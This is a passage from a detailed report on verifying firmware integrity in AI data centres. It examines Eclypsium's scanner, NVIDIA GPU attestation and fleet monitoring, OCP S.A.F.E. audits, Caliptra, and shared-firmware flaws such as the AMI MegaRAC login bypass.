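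It also assumes, unrealistically, that false alerts are spread evenly. If the operator updated every drive in the fleet before the new firmware had reached the known-good collection, eight drives per server would produce 80,000 mismatches in a day, all with the same hash. An analyst could group them by hash and ask the drive's maker about them all at once. An implant on a single server would produce a hash that appears nowhere else, and the analyst could sensibly look at that one first. Grouping fails if somebody altered the whole batch before delivery, because the malicious hash would then be the common one.

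### The price of scanning less often

If an intruder installs an implant at a random moment, the next scan comes on average half a scan interval later. That is 12 hours with daily scans, about a week with scans twice a month, and 15 days with monthly scans, which is long enough to copy a great deal of data.

Repeated scans can find an implant that an earlier scan missed by chance. But if the scanner cannot read the component that contains the implant, every monthly scan will miss it.

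Short rentals make the problem worse, because a scan every 30 days has only a 10% chance of falling within a three-day rental. A customer who installed an implant on the first day and removed it on the last would probably escape notice. Scanning each server between customers catches whatever the last customer left behind, which is the Cloudborne case, but it cannot catch an implant that the customer has already removed.

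Frequent scans also put more load on servers. Copying firmware uses more processor time and data transfer than the scanner's ordinary work, although Lenovo calls the effect minimal. Chase Snyder, another Eclypsium employee on the podcast, argued that intruders who used up one or two per cent of an AI data centre's performance could ruin it, because price competition is so tight. An operator who believes that will also examine the load from its security software. A scan that took a server out of use for five minutes every day would take up about 0.35% of its time, against 0.01% if it ran once a month. The sensible compromise is probably to read settings and versions often, and to copy full images when a server arrives, after an update and between customers.

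### Evidence that it works

No one has published an independent measurement of how often Eclypsium's service detects an implant or raises a false alarm. The 90% and 0.01% above are invented figures to illustrate the arithmetic. NIST's demonstration showed that the scanner could detect ordinary updates, which is useful, but it didn't test whether the scanner could detect changes that an attacker was trying to hide.

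Eclypsium has also not named a customer that uses the service on AI servers. It mentions "major AI cloud providers" among its clients, but its main case study on the subject identifies the customer only as a fast-growing cloud company with close ties to NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eclypsium reports that this company installed the platform within a few hours, set baselines and sent its SIEM alerts about any changes. The study doesn't mention finding any implants, or give the number of servers scanned or alerts raised.

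Eclypsium's *Case Studies* names some of the companies it covers, the best known being the cloud provider DigitalOcean. *DigitalOcean Simplifies New Acquisitions with Supply Chain Security* concerns laptops and other staff computers at a firm that DigitalOcean had bought, rather than cloud servers. DigitalOcean scanned the computers before installing its own software, set aside any that raised alerts for closer inspection, and saved almost $1 million by not replacing the rest. The study doesn't report what the closer inspection found.

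The company's figures for 2025 cover known flaws. For example, it found 3,040 devices that still had the Log4j vulnerability, a notorious flaw in widely used logging software. Finding such flaws helps the devices' owners, and finding outdated or badly configured firmware may well be most of the value customers get. But this is much easier than finding an implant, and success at it is only weak evidence that the company can find one.

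Eclypsium's other credentials are weaker still, because none of them measures detection. The company belongs to NVIDIA's Inception programme for start-ups and appears on a US government list of approved products for monitoring federal networks. Eclypsium (2026) announced in March that it had raised more than $100 million.

The lack of confirmed implants in AI data centres is hard to interpret. There may have been none, or the service may have missed them. A customer that found one would also have strong reasons to keep quiet, especially if it rents servers to other companies.

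An operator could get better evidence than anything now public by running the test itself. It could repeat the Cloudborne method on its own spare servers, making harmless changes to the firmware of a sample of components and counting how many the service reports. If the service reported all of 20 changes, the operator could be 95% confident that the detection rate for changes of that kind was at least 86%. Many components will refuse altered code, so the operator would need the makers' help or would have to use genuine firmware that is missing from the known-good collection. The test also wouldn't show whether the service can detect an implant designed to deceive the scanner.

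### The scanner as a target

A monitoring service gives attackers another target. The kernel driver has full access to every server where the operator installs it, and remote scans need passwords or keys for BMCs and network equipment. The analytics service holds a list of every unpatched flaw in the fleet and can install firmware on some hardware, so an attacker who took control of the console could use both.

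Operators can reduce these risks by running the scanner temporarily, hosting the analytics service themselves, and giving the remote scans read-only accounts. Where the components' signature checks work, they should still reject malicious firmware. Lenovo adds that the service monitors the scanner's health and integrity. This would reveal a scanner that had crashed or been clumsily altered, but it is weak protection against an attacker who controls the operating system, because the scanner runs on it.

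Going without the driver moves the risk from privileged software on each server to a single system that holds the credentials for thousands of BMCs. It also gives the operator less information.

Another drawback of the driver is that, on Linux, it can make the operating system a bit harder to check. It uses DKMS, which builds the driver separately on each machine to suit that machine's kernel (the core of the operating system). Dobry himself said on the podcast that DKMS makes it harder for an operator to know exactly which kernel code it is running.

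The tradeoff still looks worthwhile for an operator that would otherwise not inspect its firmware at all. It looks much less worthwhile for one that can get signed measurements directly from its hardware, as NVIDIA's attestation allows for one important part, the GPU.

### Finding flaws and selling protection

Eclypsium sells a product that looks for the kind of firmware flaws its researchers publicise, as The Register (2019) pointed out in its report on Cloudborne. This commercial incentive is evident in the company's marketing. Its 2021 brief for its server product opened with the claim that 80% of enterprises had suffered a firmware attack in two years, citing only an unnamed "recent industry analysis".

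The flaws themselves are real, however, and IBM confirmed Cloudborne. MacSurfer's *Supermicro hardware weaknesses let researchers backdoor an IBM cloud server* quotes HD Moore, a security researcher who did not work for Eclypsium, as saying it was "ridiculously dangerous" to use a rented server of this kind with its BMC enabled. The same article describes earlier work in which a different cloud provider also failed to detect and replace modified firmware. More recently, the US government added a flaw that Eclypsium found in AMI's MegaRAC BMC firmware to its catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. As far as Eclypsium's staff knew, it was the first of the company's discoveries to be listed there.

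Eclypsium first wrote to IBM on 6 September 2018 and waited almost six months before publishing, though it got little response for much of that time. In July 2026 the company also launched InfraTrust, a free public database of hardware security notices, which is also good advertising (Eclypsium, 2026).

The commercial interest is more likely to affect how serious a flaw sounds than whether it exists. A buyer can check the flaw against the maker's security notice. How often attackers exploit such flaws in AI data centres is much harder to check, and most people who offer an answer have a commercial interest in it.

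## NVIDIA: what a GPU reports about itself

Eclypsium's scanner runs on the server's operating system, so an intruder who controls that system can interfere with the scan. NVIDIA's recent data centre GPUs offer better evidence because each GPU hashes its own firmware and signs the result with a key that stays inside the chip. A program on another machine can then check the signature.

NVIDIA built this reporting for confidential computing, which keeps a cloud customer's data hidden even from the cloud company. A customer who distrusts the company wants proof that the GPU is genuine before sending it any data. Most of the firmware that produces the proof is closed-source. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how it behaves on NVIDIA's H100 by intercepting messages between the GPU and its driver, the software the operating system uses to control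 the GPU. They compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents.

### From a secret in the chip to a signed report

The process begins in the factory and ends with a pass or a fail.

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret key into fuses in the chip. Every GPU has a different key, and nobody can change it later. NVIDIA issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the GPU starts, code in its permanent memory begins a chain of signature checks on the firmware. The GPU mixes its fused secret with the hashes of particular pieces of firmware to make a second pair of keys, the attestation key. It uses the first key to sign a certificate for the second.
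3. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. Two come from the GPU, and three come from the driver and link the GPU to NVIDIA. The verifier replaces the driver's copy of NVIDIA's root certificate with its own, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
4. The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number that the GPU must include in its report. Without it, an intruder could save a report from a healthy GPU and replay it later.
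5. The GPU returns a report with 64 measurement records, each holding the hash of a component or setting, and signs it with the attestation key. The report also identifies the firmware and driver versions.
6. The verifier uses those versions to download NVIDIA's signed reference values and compares them with the records. If a record matches none of its permitted values, the GPU fails.

Besides hashes, the result shows whether secure boot is on and whether the GPU's debugging functions are enabled, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*. The debugging status is worth checking because a GPU in debugging mode could expose its data even if its firmware is correct.

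### One changed byte

Gu and colleagues describe the mixing of secret and firmware only in words. Schemes of this kind generally have the form

$$k = \mathrm{KDF}(s,\, H(f))$$

where $s$ is the device's secret, $f$ is the firmware and $H$ is the hash function. KDF stands for key derivation function, a calculation whose result nobody can predict without knowing the secret. The device then builds its key pair from $k$.

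Suppose a GPU's early firmware consisted of the word "hello" and somebody changed it to "Hello". Normally the GPU would refuse to start the changed firmware, because NVIDIA's signature would no longer match. But suppose a flaw in the signature check let it through.

| | Original firmware | One byte changed |
|---|---|---|
| Secret in the fuses | $s$ | $s$ |
| NVIDIA's certificate for the device | Valid | Valid |
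| Measurement | 2cf24dba... | 185f8db3... |
| Attestation key | Built from $k$ | Built from an unrelated number |
| Signature on the report | Valid | Valid |
| Comparison with reference values | Match | Mismatch |

The signature remains valid because the report still comes from a genuine GPU. Only the final comparison with the reference values reveals the change, so an operator that checked the certificates but skipped this step would accept the altered firmware.

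The attestation certificate makes it difficult for the altered firmware to put the old hash in its report, because the certificate contains an identifier for the firmware. In designs of this kind, permanent code computes that identifier before the firmware runs. NVIDIA's verifier compares the identifier with the report, so a false hash should produce a mismatch. The altered firmware also can't sign with the old attestation key, because deriving that key requires the old firmware's hash.

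This protection is strongest for the firmware that starts first. Code that loads later may not affect the key, in which case the verifier relies on the earlier code to have measured the later code correctly.

A TPM handles the same change differently, because it combines all its measurements into one running value. Over two stages of start-up, with measurements $m_1$ and $m_2$, this gives

$$v_1 = H(v_0 \,\|\, m_1), \qquad v_2 = H(v_1 \,\|\, m_2)$$

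A changed byte in the first stage changes $m_1$, then $v_1$, then $v_2$, even though the second stage is identical. The verifier can tell from the final value that something changed, but needs a log of the separate measurements to find out what. The GPU's report instead keeps its hashes in separate records, and one of NVIDIA's older result formats lists the numbers of the records that failed.

### A false alarm and a modified driver

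Some healthy Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100) have failed attestation because of a repair. When diagnostics found a faulty memory channel, NVIDIA permanently turned the channel off by changing fuses in the chip. This saved customers from returning the GPU, but it changed the GPU's measurements, and older drivers did not recognise the new measurements as legitimate. Installing driver version 550.127.05 or later fixed the problem.

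An operator with a failing GPU should therefore update the driver and test again before assuming an attack. If the GPU still fails, the old driver doesn't explain the failure. False failures are expensive in AI data centres. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), one bad signal can lead an operator to wrongly reject hardware worth millions.

The opposite error is easier to overlook. A user on NVIDIA's developer forum assumed that the measurements labelled "driver" in NVIDIA's results covered the driver itself, then loaded a modified driver and found that the check still passed. The reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* was that the GPU measures its fuses, the firmware in its flash memory and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. NVIDIA's attestation does not directly check the driver, which runs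 on the main processor.

In confidential computing, the main processor's attestation can fill this gap by measuring the software in the customer's virtual machine. On an ordinary server, the operator needs to check the driver separately.

### Reading signed measurements through the BMC

The messages between driver and GPU follow a standard, the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). It defines how one component requests another's certificates, sends it a nonce and receives signed measurements. Because SPDM is a standard, components other than GPUs can use it, and a BMC can make the requests. A monitoring service can then get signed measurements without installing anything on the server's operating system.

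NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* shows how this works on a BlueField DPU, which has its own BMC. The monitor logs in to that BMC through Redfish and requests a list of the components that can attest. The two components are a security controller, with measurements of the card's processors and network functions, and a root-of-trust chip, with measurements of the BMC's firmware.

The monitor downloads the chosen component's certificates and sends a 32-byte nonce. It can request particular measurements or all of them. The BMC returns a task number, and the monitor polls until the task finishes, then downloads the signed data. The monitor must verify the signature and compare the hashes with reference values itself. The BMC logs every request in its event log, so an operator can see when someone last requested measurements.

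This is a big improvement on Redfish's ordinary firmware inventory, which a compromised BMC could falsify, because the signature comes from a different component. The BMC could block the request, which should raise an alarm, but it could not forge the answer without the signing key. The signed answer is close to the verifiable hash that Eclypsium's Wes Dobry wanted from BMC makers, though it covers the BMC on the DPU and not the server's main BMC.

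Even with a nonce, a compromised BMC could forward the request to a healthy DPU in another server and return that card's answer, which would be fresh and correctly signed. To catch this, the monitor needs a record of which certificate belongs in which server, and the obvious time to make that record is during the acceptance check.

### NVIDIA's keys and NVIDIA's reference values

NVIDIA signs the firmware, certifies the keys, publishes the reference values and decides which certificates to revoke. An operator can also send a GPU's report to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), a cloud service that checks the report against the reference values and returns a signed result. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends this arrangement in its title. The operator can instead run the verifier itself, as in the process that Gu and colleagues traced, but that verifier still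 gets its reference values and revocation notices from NVIDIA.

Other companies' verifiers don't remove the dependence on NVIDIA. Intel (2026) can now check a protected virtual machine and its NVIDIA GPUs together, but it built this service in collaboration with NVIDIA. SPDM also allows a device to hold several certificate chains, which could include one from the owner, but BlueField's BMC supports only the slot that holds NVIDIA's chain.

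Most operators can probably accept this, because they already trust NVIDIA to make the GPU. But it means that attestation cannot detect malicious code in an official release, and neither can a comparison with Eclypsium's known-good collection. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a software hash is meaningful only when it is tied to something like a code audit. An open design for the root of trust, such as Caliptra, would at least let outsiders inspect that part.

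Official firmware can also contain mistakes. Gu and colleagues found that the H100's confidential mode encrypted the contents of some control messages but left most of the information about them readable. Someone who controlled the server could follow these messages and might be able to reorder them or suppress some. The researchers also read all the roughly 4.2 million addresses through which a server can reach the GPU's control registers. Confidential mode hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 still returned values, and NVIDIA has not publicly documented what each one does. A GPU with these weaknesses would pass attestation, since its firmware is exactly what NVIDIA released. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

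### After the firmware has loaded

A fresh report may contain old measurements. The nonce proves that the GPU signed the report after receiving the request, but the GPU could have taken the hashes when the firmware loaded, perhaps weeks earlier. Even a new hash of unchanged code would not show what the code was doing.

Malicious input can make a flawed GPU program run its own instructions in an order its author never intended, without changing the program's hash. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to detect this. The system works out in advance which steps can legitimately follow one another in a program. It then records the steps the program takes on the GPU and reports any that should not follow the one before.

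The researchers, most of them at NVIDIA, reproduced an earlier attack on a program with two small functions. One added 1 to a number, and the other added 10 and should never have run. The verifier found that every step of a normal run matched the expected pattern. When the attack made the second function run, the verifier immediately flagged the jump into it, which a check at loading would have missed.

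WarpGuard also records which GPU program the main processor launches and with what settings. These records could reveal that someone has swapped one approved program for another, such as replacing an obstacle detector with a different model that usually finds no obstacles. The researchers argued that their design would catch such a swap but did not test this claim, and their prototype requires a person to inspect the launch records.

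The cost is severe.

| Workload | Detailed tracing | Coarser tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific benchmarks (SPECaccel) | 2.4 to 128 times slower, mean 39.3 | 1.2 to 113 times slower, mean 26.7 |
| Eight AI models answering queries | 15.5 to 120 times slower | 1.9 to 6.9 times slower |

A thousand GPUs would do the work of about 526 if they ran 1.9 times slower, and of 145 if they ran 6.9 times slower. If Eclypsium's Chase Snyder is right that losing one or two per cent of performance could ruin an AI data centre, none would accept either slowdown for ordinary work.

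Most of the slowdown came from the general-purpose tools that WarpGuard uses to observe programs, so better hardware could reduce it a lot. Some CPUs have built-in tracing that slows programs by less than 5%, but Lindenmeier and colleagues know of no public equivalent on NVIDIA's GPUs. They ran all their tests on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices, and the server benchmarks pushed it to its limits, so the figures for a data centre GPU could be quite different.

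WarpGuard would not replace firmware attestation, even if it added no overhead. It relies on the operating system and drivers being uncompromised, and it checks programs rather than the firmware beneath them. It would probably also miss the attack that Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstrated, which altered a model's weights in memory. Weights are data, so a program can still run the correct steps after they have been altered.

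### A genuine report from somebody else's GPU

Attestation also depends on the physical security of the server. In October 2025, researchers disclosed an attack on the confidential computing features of Intel and AMD processors, which NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) reports that physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment were enough to extract an Intel processor's attestation key. With that key, the researchers could sign false reports about the processor and its software.

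The researchers took the attestation of a GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own, so they did not need to forge anything from NVIDIA. The NVIDIA check passed while their workload ran without any protection. This worked because a GPU's report identifies the GPU but does not show which server it is in. The customer relies on the processor's attestation for that connection, and the researchers could now forge it.

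In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel states that the research does not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the underlying weakness in current processors with an update, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

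The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a company that checks GPUs in its own locked data centre, because the company already controls who can reach them. It is much less satisfactory for a customer who bought confidential computing to avoid having to trust the cloud company, because the cloud company's staff have physical access. Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying that the server is in a secure location, or accepting only particular processors that the customer knows to be in one, but both measures require some of the trust that the customer had hoped to avoid.

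### NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring service

In December 2025 NVIDIA announced software for monitoring fleets of GPUs. It released the finished service, Fleet Intelligence, in May 2026, as Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported. The service is optional and free for owners, operators and cloud tenants of NVIDIA's data centre GPUs.

An operator that does opt in installs an agent on each server. Most of what the agent reads concerns performance and reliability:

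- power use and temperature
- how busy the GPUs are
- memory errors
- the health of the links between GPUs
- driver and firmware versions

The agent also collects signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to the Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or a fail. NVIDIA runs this check daily or when the operator requests it, whereas confidential computing typically checks only once, at start-up. Both checks have the same limits on what a measurement can show.

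The integrity check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Owners of Hopper GPUs get the other monitoring without it, even though Hopper introduced confidential computing. A failed check has no automatic effect on the GPU, because the agent can read the server's state but not change it. The operator's staff have to notice the failure on the dashboard or in a report and take the GPU out of service themselves.

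The data goes to a portal that NVIDIA hosts, so both NVIDIA and the operator hold it. NVIDIA also gathers anonymous fault data across all its customers and plans to use it to predict failures. The Remote Attestation Service collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity, and NVIDIA promises to delete this data when it no longer needs it to run, secure or debug the service. TechSpot reports that the dashboard shows where the GPUs physically are.

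Location had become a sensitive subject by then. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a Hopper GPU that NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in the United States for tracking functions in exported chips, but it published no technical evidence of a back door. NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors.

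The December announcement does not mention China but repeats the denial: "NVIDIA GPUs do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors." Wccftech, citing Reuters, quotes a further statement that no feature of the GPUs allows NVIDIA or anyone else to disable them remotely.

The monitoring software is consistent with that denial. It can reveal a GPU's location, but only if the owner installs it, which a smuggler presumably wouldn't do. NVIDIA has also published the agent's source code, so an operator can read the code and save samples of the data the agent sends.

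None of this answers the Chinese regulator's question, which was about the chip. The GPU's firmware is still closed, and passing attestation would not rule out a back door that NVIDIA had put in the firmware, because that firmware would match NVIDIA's reference values. Better evidence would have to come from someone outside the company who had read the firmware's source code.

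## OCP S.A.F.E.: paying an outside laboratory to review firmware

Authentic firmware can be badly written. If the maker left a password in the code, every machine running that release will still pass attestation. To find such mistakes reliably, somebody has to read the source code, which many makers of server parts keep secret.

Large cloud companies hired outside firms to audit their suppliers' firmware. These audits duplicated a lot of work, and suppliers had competitive reasons not to share their code. In October 2023 the Open Compute Project (OCP), a non-profit organisation through which data centre operators and hardware makers share designs, launched S.A.F.E., a common audit scheme. Microsoft and Google started it with OCP, according to Bryankel (2023) on Microsoft's blog. The Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) sets out the rules. An approved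 laboratory reads the source code in confidence, and every customer can use the published result.

### What the laboratory does

The vendor chooses a laboratory from the approved list and pays for the review. A customer can request a review, but the vendor still chooses the laboratory. Atredis Partners was among the first three laboratories, and others include NCC Group, IOActive, Keysight and Tetrel.

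A committee at OCP approves the laboratories and gives most weight to their sample reports. The reports must show that a laboratory can find flaws and can also justify its belief that a particular flaw is absent, which takes more work. A new laboratory spends a year on probation. The committee must then reapprove it every one to three years.

Each review starts with a threat model, a document that lists who might attack the device, through which connections, and what they would want from it. The vendor then provides source code, design documents and access to its engineers. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes three review scopes, each building on the one before.

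- **Scope 1** covers the code and its design. The laboratory looks for ways around secure boot, passwords or keys left in the code, memory errors, forgotten debugging functions and outdated libraries.
- **Scope 2** adds the boundaries between parts of the device. In one product, NCC Group found an unclear boundary between the main system and a new protected area, which let one attack the other.
- **Scope 3** adds physical attacks, such as disturbing a chip electrically so that it skips a security check.

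A processor might get a Scope 3 review for its root of trust and only Scope 2 for the rest.

The laboratory gives the vendor a detailed private report. The vendor fixes what it can, the laboratory tests the fixes, and the vendor decides whether to publish a short version of the report.

### Reading a short report

The short report is a small file that a program can read. For an invented solid-state drive, it might contain this:

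| Field | Example | What an operator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Vendor's name and drive model | Which device the laboratory reviewed |
| Firmware | Version 4.1, hash 2cf24dba... | The exact release |
| Scope | 1 | Nobody tested physical attacks |
| Findings | One, severity 5.3: a diagnostic command needs no password | What is still wrong |
| Signature | The laboratory's | Nobody has edited the report |

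The severity score uses CVSS, the 10-point scale on which Eclypsium rated Cloudborne 9.3. Each finding has only a brief summary, and according to IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, the report omits the names of the affected functions and modules. This gives attackers less help but also makes the problem harder for an operator to judge.

An empty list of findings is hard to interpret because the report gives the results after the vendor's fixes. NCC Group found 26 vulnerabilities in Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, and the developers fixed them before publication. A vendor can also leave out a flaw that needs more time to fix, typically for up to 90 days. The list could be empty because the code was good, because the vendor repaired a lot of bad code, or because the vendor is withholding a serious flaw it has not yet fixed.

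Kondziela and colleagues state that a S.A.F.E. review has no concept of passing or failing. Yet OCP lists products with published reviews as "S.A.F.E. Approved" and lets them carry a logo. Vendors make stronger claims, as when Virtium calls its boot drive "formally certified". A buyer who sees those words without opening the report could easily assume that the laboratory found nothing wrong.

### Accepting only reviewed firmware

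An operator could download these reports, check the laboratories' signatures, decide which findings it can tolerate and list the hashes of the firmware it accepts. It could then admit to its network only devices whose firmware hashes are on the list.

The two hashes can be hard to match because the report identifies a firmware release, while the device may measure its code in several pieces, together with its settings. In that case, the operator needs reference values from the vendor to connect them. Solidigm's *D7-PS10xx Device Attestation Reference Manifests* provides these values for one family of drives, with separate files for different models, sizes and firmware versions. The files are in CoRIM, a standard format that S.A.F.E. reports now also use, so one program could in principle read both.

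Suppose the drive's vendor releases version 4.2 a week later. No report lists the new hash, 185f8db3..., so the rule rejects the update. S.A.F.E. requires a review of every production version, but the laboratory can focus on the changes. IOActive expects this to cut the code-reading effort by 75–90%. NCC Group (2023) spent 30 person-days on Caliptra, so a comparable follow-up would take between 3 and 7.5 person-days. The percentage is IOActive's forecast for its own service, and nobody has published measurements.

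If version 4.2 fixes a flaw that attackers already know about, waiting even a few days for a review could be worse than running unreviewed code. A sensible operator would probably install urgent fixes at once and require a review afterwards. But if that review finds a problem, the operator may be unable to return to the last reviewed version, because good firmware blocks downgrades to stop attackers from bringing back old flaws.

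Microsoft has a looser rule for the third-party start-up code it signs for use with secure boot. The October 2025 update of *Microsoft UEFI Signing Requirements* (kevintremblay, 2021) requires a S.A.F.E. audit at least every 12 months, and another after a known vulnerability or a substantial change to the code. Smaller changes can be signed between audits, so Microsoft's signature shows that a laboratory reviewed the product within the past year or so, though perhaps in a slightly different version. Some start-up programs that have their own review process are exempt.

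The amount of work explains why the programme wants customers to share reviews. If each of the 21 kinds of part in a DGX B300 had four updates a year, the 84 follow-up reviews would take 252 to 630 person-days, at 3 to 7.5 person-days each. That is too much for most operators but modest for the whole industry. The true figure is probably higher, since the firmware of a BMC or GPU is much larger than Caliptra.

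### The devices with reviews

Laboratories and vendors have announced these reviews:

| Type of device | Reviews announced | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | 3 | Two from SK hynix, one from Virtium |
| Root of trust | 1 | Caliptra |
| BMC firmware | 1 | AMI's open-source MegaRAC edition |
| GPU | 0 | |
| Complete AI server | 0 | |

IOActive's *Introduction & Importance of OCP S.A.F.E* (2026) refers to the earlier SK hynix report, which covers threat modelling. Keysight (2025) reviewed the later drive. The table is based on announcements, and OCP's public repository may well contain more reports, including some on GPUs. An operator should check the repository before concluding that a part has no report.

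The BMC entry is of limited use to an operator because it gives no hash to compare with the BMC in the rack. AMI's *MegaRAC OneTree Community Edition 2.1 Achieves OCP S.A.F.E. Compliance* (2025) quotes Rob Wood of Tetrel, the laboratory that did the review, as saying that the framework now allows reviews of source code before it is packaged as firmware. A server maker that builds its BMC firmware from this code, probably with its own additions, will get a file with a different hash. The review is still some evidence about the shared code, but it does not cover the maker's additions.

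On these announcements, an operator that accepted only reviewed firmware could not start a B300 at all.

### Caliptra: a root of trust that anyone can read

Customers who rely on a S.A.F.E. review must trust a laboratory that has read confidential code. Caliptra, a project founded by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, instead makes one part of the device public. It publishes the circuit design and firmware of a small root of trust that other companies can build into their chips. This root of trust gives the chip an identity that is hard to forge, measures its firmware and supplies evidence for attestation.

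The published material includes the code in Caliptra's permanent memory, which nothing checks before it runs. According to the CHIPS Alliance specification, this code runs later firmware only if the manufacturer has signed that firmware twice, once with a conventional method and once with a method meant to resist quantum computers. Anyone can read the code to see whether it checks both signatures.

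Two NCC Group consultants reviewed Caliptra's published code in August and September 2023 and found 26 vulnerabilities, and the retest found a new issue. Publishing code does not make it secure, but it does let outsiders repeat the review without the vendor's permission, which they cannot do for a closed GPU.

Caliptra covers only the root of trust, and the much larger body of firmware that it measures can remain secret. A chip maker could also make mistakes when adding Caliptra to its own design. Tetrel's *Open Compute Project* describes audits that check for such mistakes before a vendor may use the Caliptra trademark. Even after an audit, a buyer cannot easily confirm that the circuits in a finished chip match the published design. NVIDIA was a founder, but any particular NVIDIA GPU may not contain Caliptra.

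### S.O.L.I.D.: a list of minimum requirements

Because S.A.F.E. has no pass mark, a device with weak protections can have a perfectly valid report. In January 2026 OCP added a list of requirements called S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices), which Hummel (2026) set out in *Requirements*. Several of them would make a monitoring service's work easier:

- The root of trust measures everything that affects security, including settings and debugging functions, and measures firmware again whenever it reloads.
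- The device reports these measurements on request through SPDM, the protocol that NVIDIA's GPUs use.
- The vendor supplies an SBOM with every release.
- Nobody can change firmware after start-up has finished, so an intruder on a running server cannot leave an implant there.
- A S.A.F.E. laboratory reviews the product, and the short report is public.

Hummel also prefers devices that check two signatures, the vendor's and the customer's. An operator could then sign only reviewed releases, and its devices would not run any others. This would be a much stronger control than a list in a monitoring program, which can report unreviewed firmware but may not be able to stop it from running.

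The list of requirements varies by type of device. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, an article that promotes Keysight's review service, explains that GPUs must meet extra requirements for memory and the root of trust. Vendors declare which requirements they meet, and laboratories check the declarations during S.A.F.E. reviews. If a device misses a requirement, the laboratory records whether the device is still secure.

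The article's further claim that the two programmes together make a product's security publicly visible is too optimistic. According to IOActive, any required protections that a product lacks are listed in the long report, which is confidential. IOActive now calls the list of requirements "OCP S.A.F.E. Product Requirements", which appears to be S.O.L.I.D. under a new name. A large cloud company can ask for the details under a confidentiality agreement, but a small operator that reads only the short report may never learn that a drive lacks a required protection.

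### The vendor chooses the laboratory and controls the report

Under S.A.F.E., the vendor hires its own reviewer. A laboratory that wants repeat business therefore has a reason to be lenient, and a vendor could look for the most lenient laboratory.

OCP's main safeguard is its power to suspend or revoke a laboratory's approval, for instance for endorsing firmware with a password written into the code. A laboratory also cannot belong to a company it audits or have ties to a firm that sells exploits, and it can refuse to issue a short report if the vendor withholds too much information. The programme's leaders come from Google and Microsoft, which buy a great deal of hardware and suffer if reviews are poor. These safeguards help, but they would catch a scandalous report more easily than a hurried one.

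Those involved also often have more than one role. Microsoft helped found both S.A.F.E. and Caliptra, then commissioned the Caliptra review from NCC Group, which had helped write the review methods. Wood credits Tetrel's work with AMI, its client, for the rule change on unpackaged source code. The result is reassuring in Caliptra's case, because NCC Group found many flaws and published its full report.

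The vendor's control over publication is harder to defend. A vendor can keep a bad review private, and outsiders then cannot tell the product from one that was never reviewed. S.O.L.I.D. requires publication, but only customers can enforce this, by refusing to buy products without a published report.

Limited scope is a smaller problem because the vendor has to publish a document describing what the laboratory examined, though the operator still has to read it. The operator should also ask how the laboratory established that the firmware file named in the report was built from the source code it read. IOActive includes the vendor's build process in a Scope 1 review, but the main framework document does not require the laboratory to build the firmware itself and compare the hashes.

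Nobody has published an estimate of how many flaws these reviews miss. From January 2027 OCP will require laboratories to use AI as well as human reviewers, which could help a lot, but the programme would still need a way to measure the improvement. One possibility is to give the same code to two laboratories that don't share their results. If they find $n_1$ and $n_2$ flaws, with $m$ in common, a rough estimate of the total is

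$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose the first laboratory finds 26 flaws, the second finds 20, and 13 flaws are on both lists. The estimated total is 40, of which the laboratories have found 33 between them and missed 7. The real total would probably be higher, because both laboratories tend to find the easy ones.

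## Two flaws in shared firmware: AMI MegaRAC and EDK II

Server makers write only part of the firmware they ship. Much of the rest comes from a few suppliers, so a mistake that reviewers miss in one supplier's code can reach many brands of server. Each maker then signs the faulty firmware as its own, and integrity checks correctly pass it because nobody has changed it.

Two recent flaws spread this way. One let attackers bypass the login of MegaRAC, the BMC firmware that AMI sells to server makers. The other was a memory error in EDK II, the open-source code that most makers use as the base of their UEFI firmware.

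### A way past the BMC's login

Eclypsium disclosed the MegaRAC flaw, catalogued as CVE-2024-54085, in March 2025. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reported its severity as 10.0, the highest possible score. Anyone who could reach the BMC's Redfish interface, over the network or from the server itself, could skip the login and then control the server, install ransomware, alter firmware or permanently disable the motherboard.

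Eclypsium had found two serious MegaRAC flaws in 2023. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* reports that the new flaw resembled one of them, which also let attackers bypass the login.

Daily Security Review's *Critical MegaRAC Bug Lets Attackers Hijack and Brick Servers* reports that more than a dozen server vendors use MegaRAC, including HPE, Asus and ASRock. Greenbone, which sells vulnerability scanners, also names NVIDIA and Tyan. A server's brand isn't enough to tell whether it has the flaw, because a maker can use MegaRAC on some models and different firmware on others.

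AMI released its fix on 11 March 2025, and Greenbone lists HPE and Lenovo as the makers that had already issued updates. The CVE Program's record links to a notice from the storage company NetApp, whose number contains the date 28 March. Each brand publishes its own notices, so an operator with servers from several makers has to check each maker's notices.

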